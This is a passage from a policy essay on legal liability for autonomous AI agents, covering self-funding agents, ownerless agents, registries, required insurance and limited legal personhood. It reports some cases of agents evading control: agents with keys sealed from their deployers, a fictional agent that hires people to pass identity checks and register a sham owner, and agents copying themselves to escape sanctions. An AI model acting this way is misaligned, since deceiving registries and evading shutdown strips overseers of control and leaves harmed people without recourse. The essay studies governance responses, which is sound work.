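An agent that pays its own running costs could continue for much longer. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents have their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue digital tokens to raise money and create successor agents. Secure hardware can seal an agent's cryptographic keys so that even the person who deployed the agent can't extract them. Such an agent stops when it runs out of money, but anyone can restart it by sending more. Spore.fun shows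 that self-funding agents exist, but it doesn't show that ownerless agents are common.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a newsletter business that runs without people and keeps collecting payments after the record of its ownership is lost. An owner could also deliberately make an agent untraceable to avoid tax. Fagan proposes that when nobody can trace an agent's owner, the first person to take control of it should become its new owner. If the agent is not worth having, the government or a charity could offer a reward for capturing it.

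This would give the agent someone to answer for what it does next. It would help past victims less, because few people would claim an agent that came with debts for earlier harm. If the new owner did not inherit those debts, the original owner could erase them by having a friend claim the agent.

### Registration, required assets and limited personhood

A registry could prevent some agents from becoming ownerless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system that would refuse to register an agent with unclear ownership. A registered agent would lose its authority if its credential expired or it went too long without checking in, and participating services would then turn it away. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend giving agents a limited lifespan and extending an agent's shutdown order to any others it has started. These measures work only if banks, cloud companies and merchants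 enforce them, and an agent could move to services that don't.

A registry can also contain false owners. Hu and Fangting invent a fictional technical standard from 2035 that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. In their story, an agent hires people to pass identity checks and registers a sham owner. People already put false owners in company registers, so a registry of agents would have to check that the listed person controls the agent.

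If agents had to hold registered capital or insurance, victims would have something to claim even if nobody could find the owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests this requirement and compares the assets to the *peculium* in Roman law, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and that limited the owner's liability. The paper also draws on maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

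Leibo and colleagues go further and suggest giving some agents a limited form of legal personhood. Such an agent could make contracts and be sued, without having the right to vote or being presumed conscious. They argue that requiring a human owner is not enough, because the owner may disappear or say that they could not have foreseen what the agent did. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) also treats legal personhood as a practical tool for organising liability and assets, and notes that companies and trusts have legal status without being conscious.

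The main objection to AI personhood is that it could protect the people who profit. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports critics' warning that personhood would become a "liability shield" for developers and deployers. The paper also describes a proposal under which the AI would have to carry insurance and its creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Anat Lior rejects the idea of an "electronic person" and would hold the developer or maker accountable.

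Suppose an owner puts $10,000 into an agent's fund and withdraws $200,000 in profit over a year. The agent then causes $150,000 in losses. If only the agent is liable, the victims receive at most $10,000 and the owner keeps the $200,000. Limited companies create a similar risk, but a sanctioned agent may be able to start again much more easily than a company. Leibo and colleagues warn that it could copy itself and obtain new credentials, so a registry would have to track which agents descend from which.

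This is a strong reason not to let an agent's liability replace that of a known owner. The objection is weaker when nobody can find an owner, but a special rule for such agents would reward owners for hiding. Required insurance avoids much of this problem. An insurer can pay a claim, or a court can seize a fund, without anyone deciding that the agent is a legal person. The owner, once found, should remain liable for losses above the insured amount.

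None of this guarantees that victims will be paid when an unregistered agent has no insurance. Services can refuse to deal with the agent, and the issuers of some cryptocurrencies can freeze its money. If courts can't reach its assets, making the agent a legal person would let victims sue it but not collect any money.
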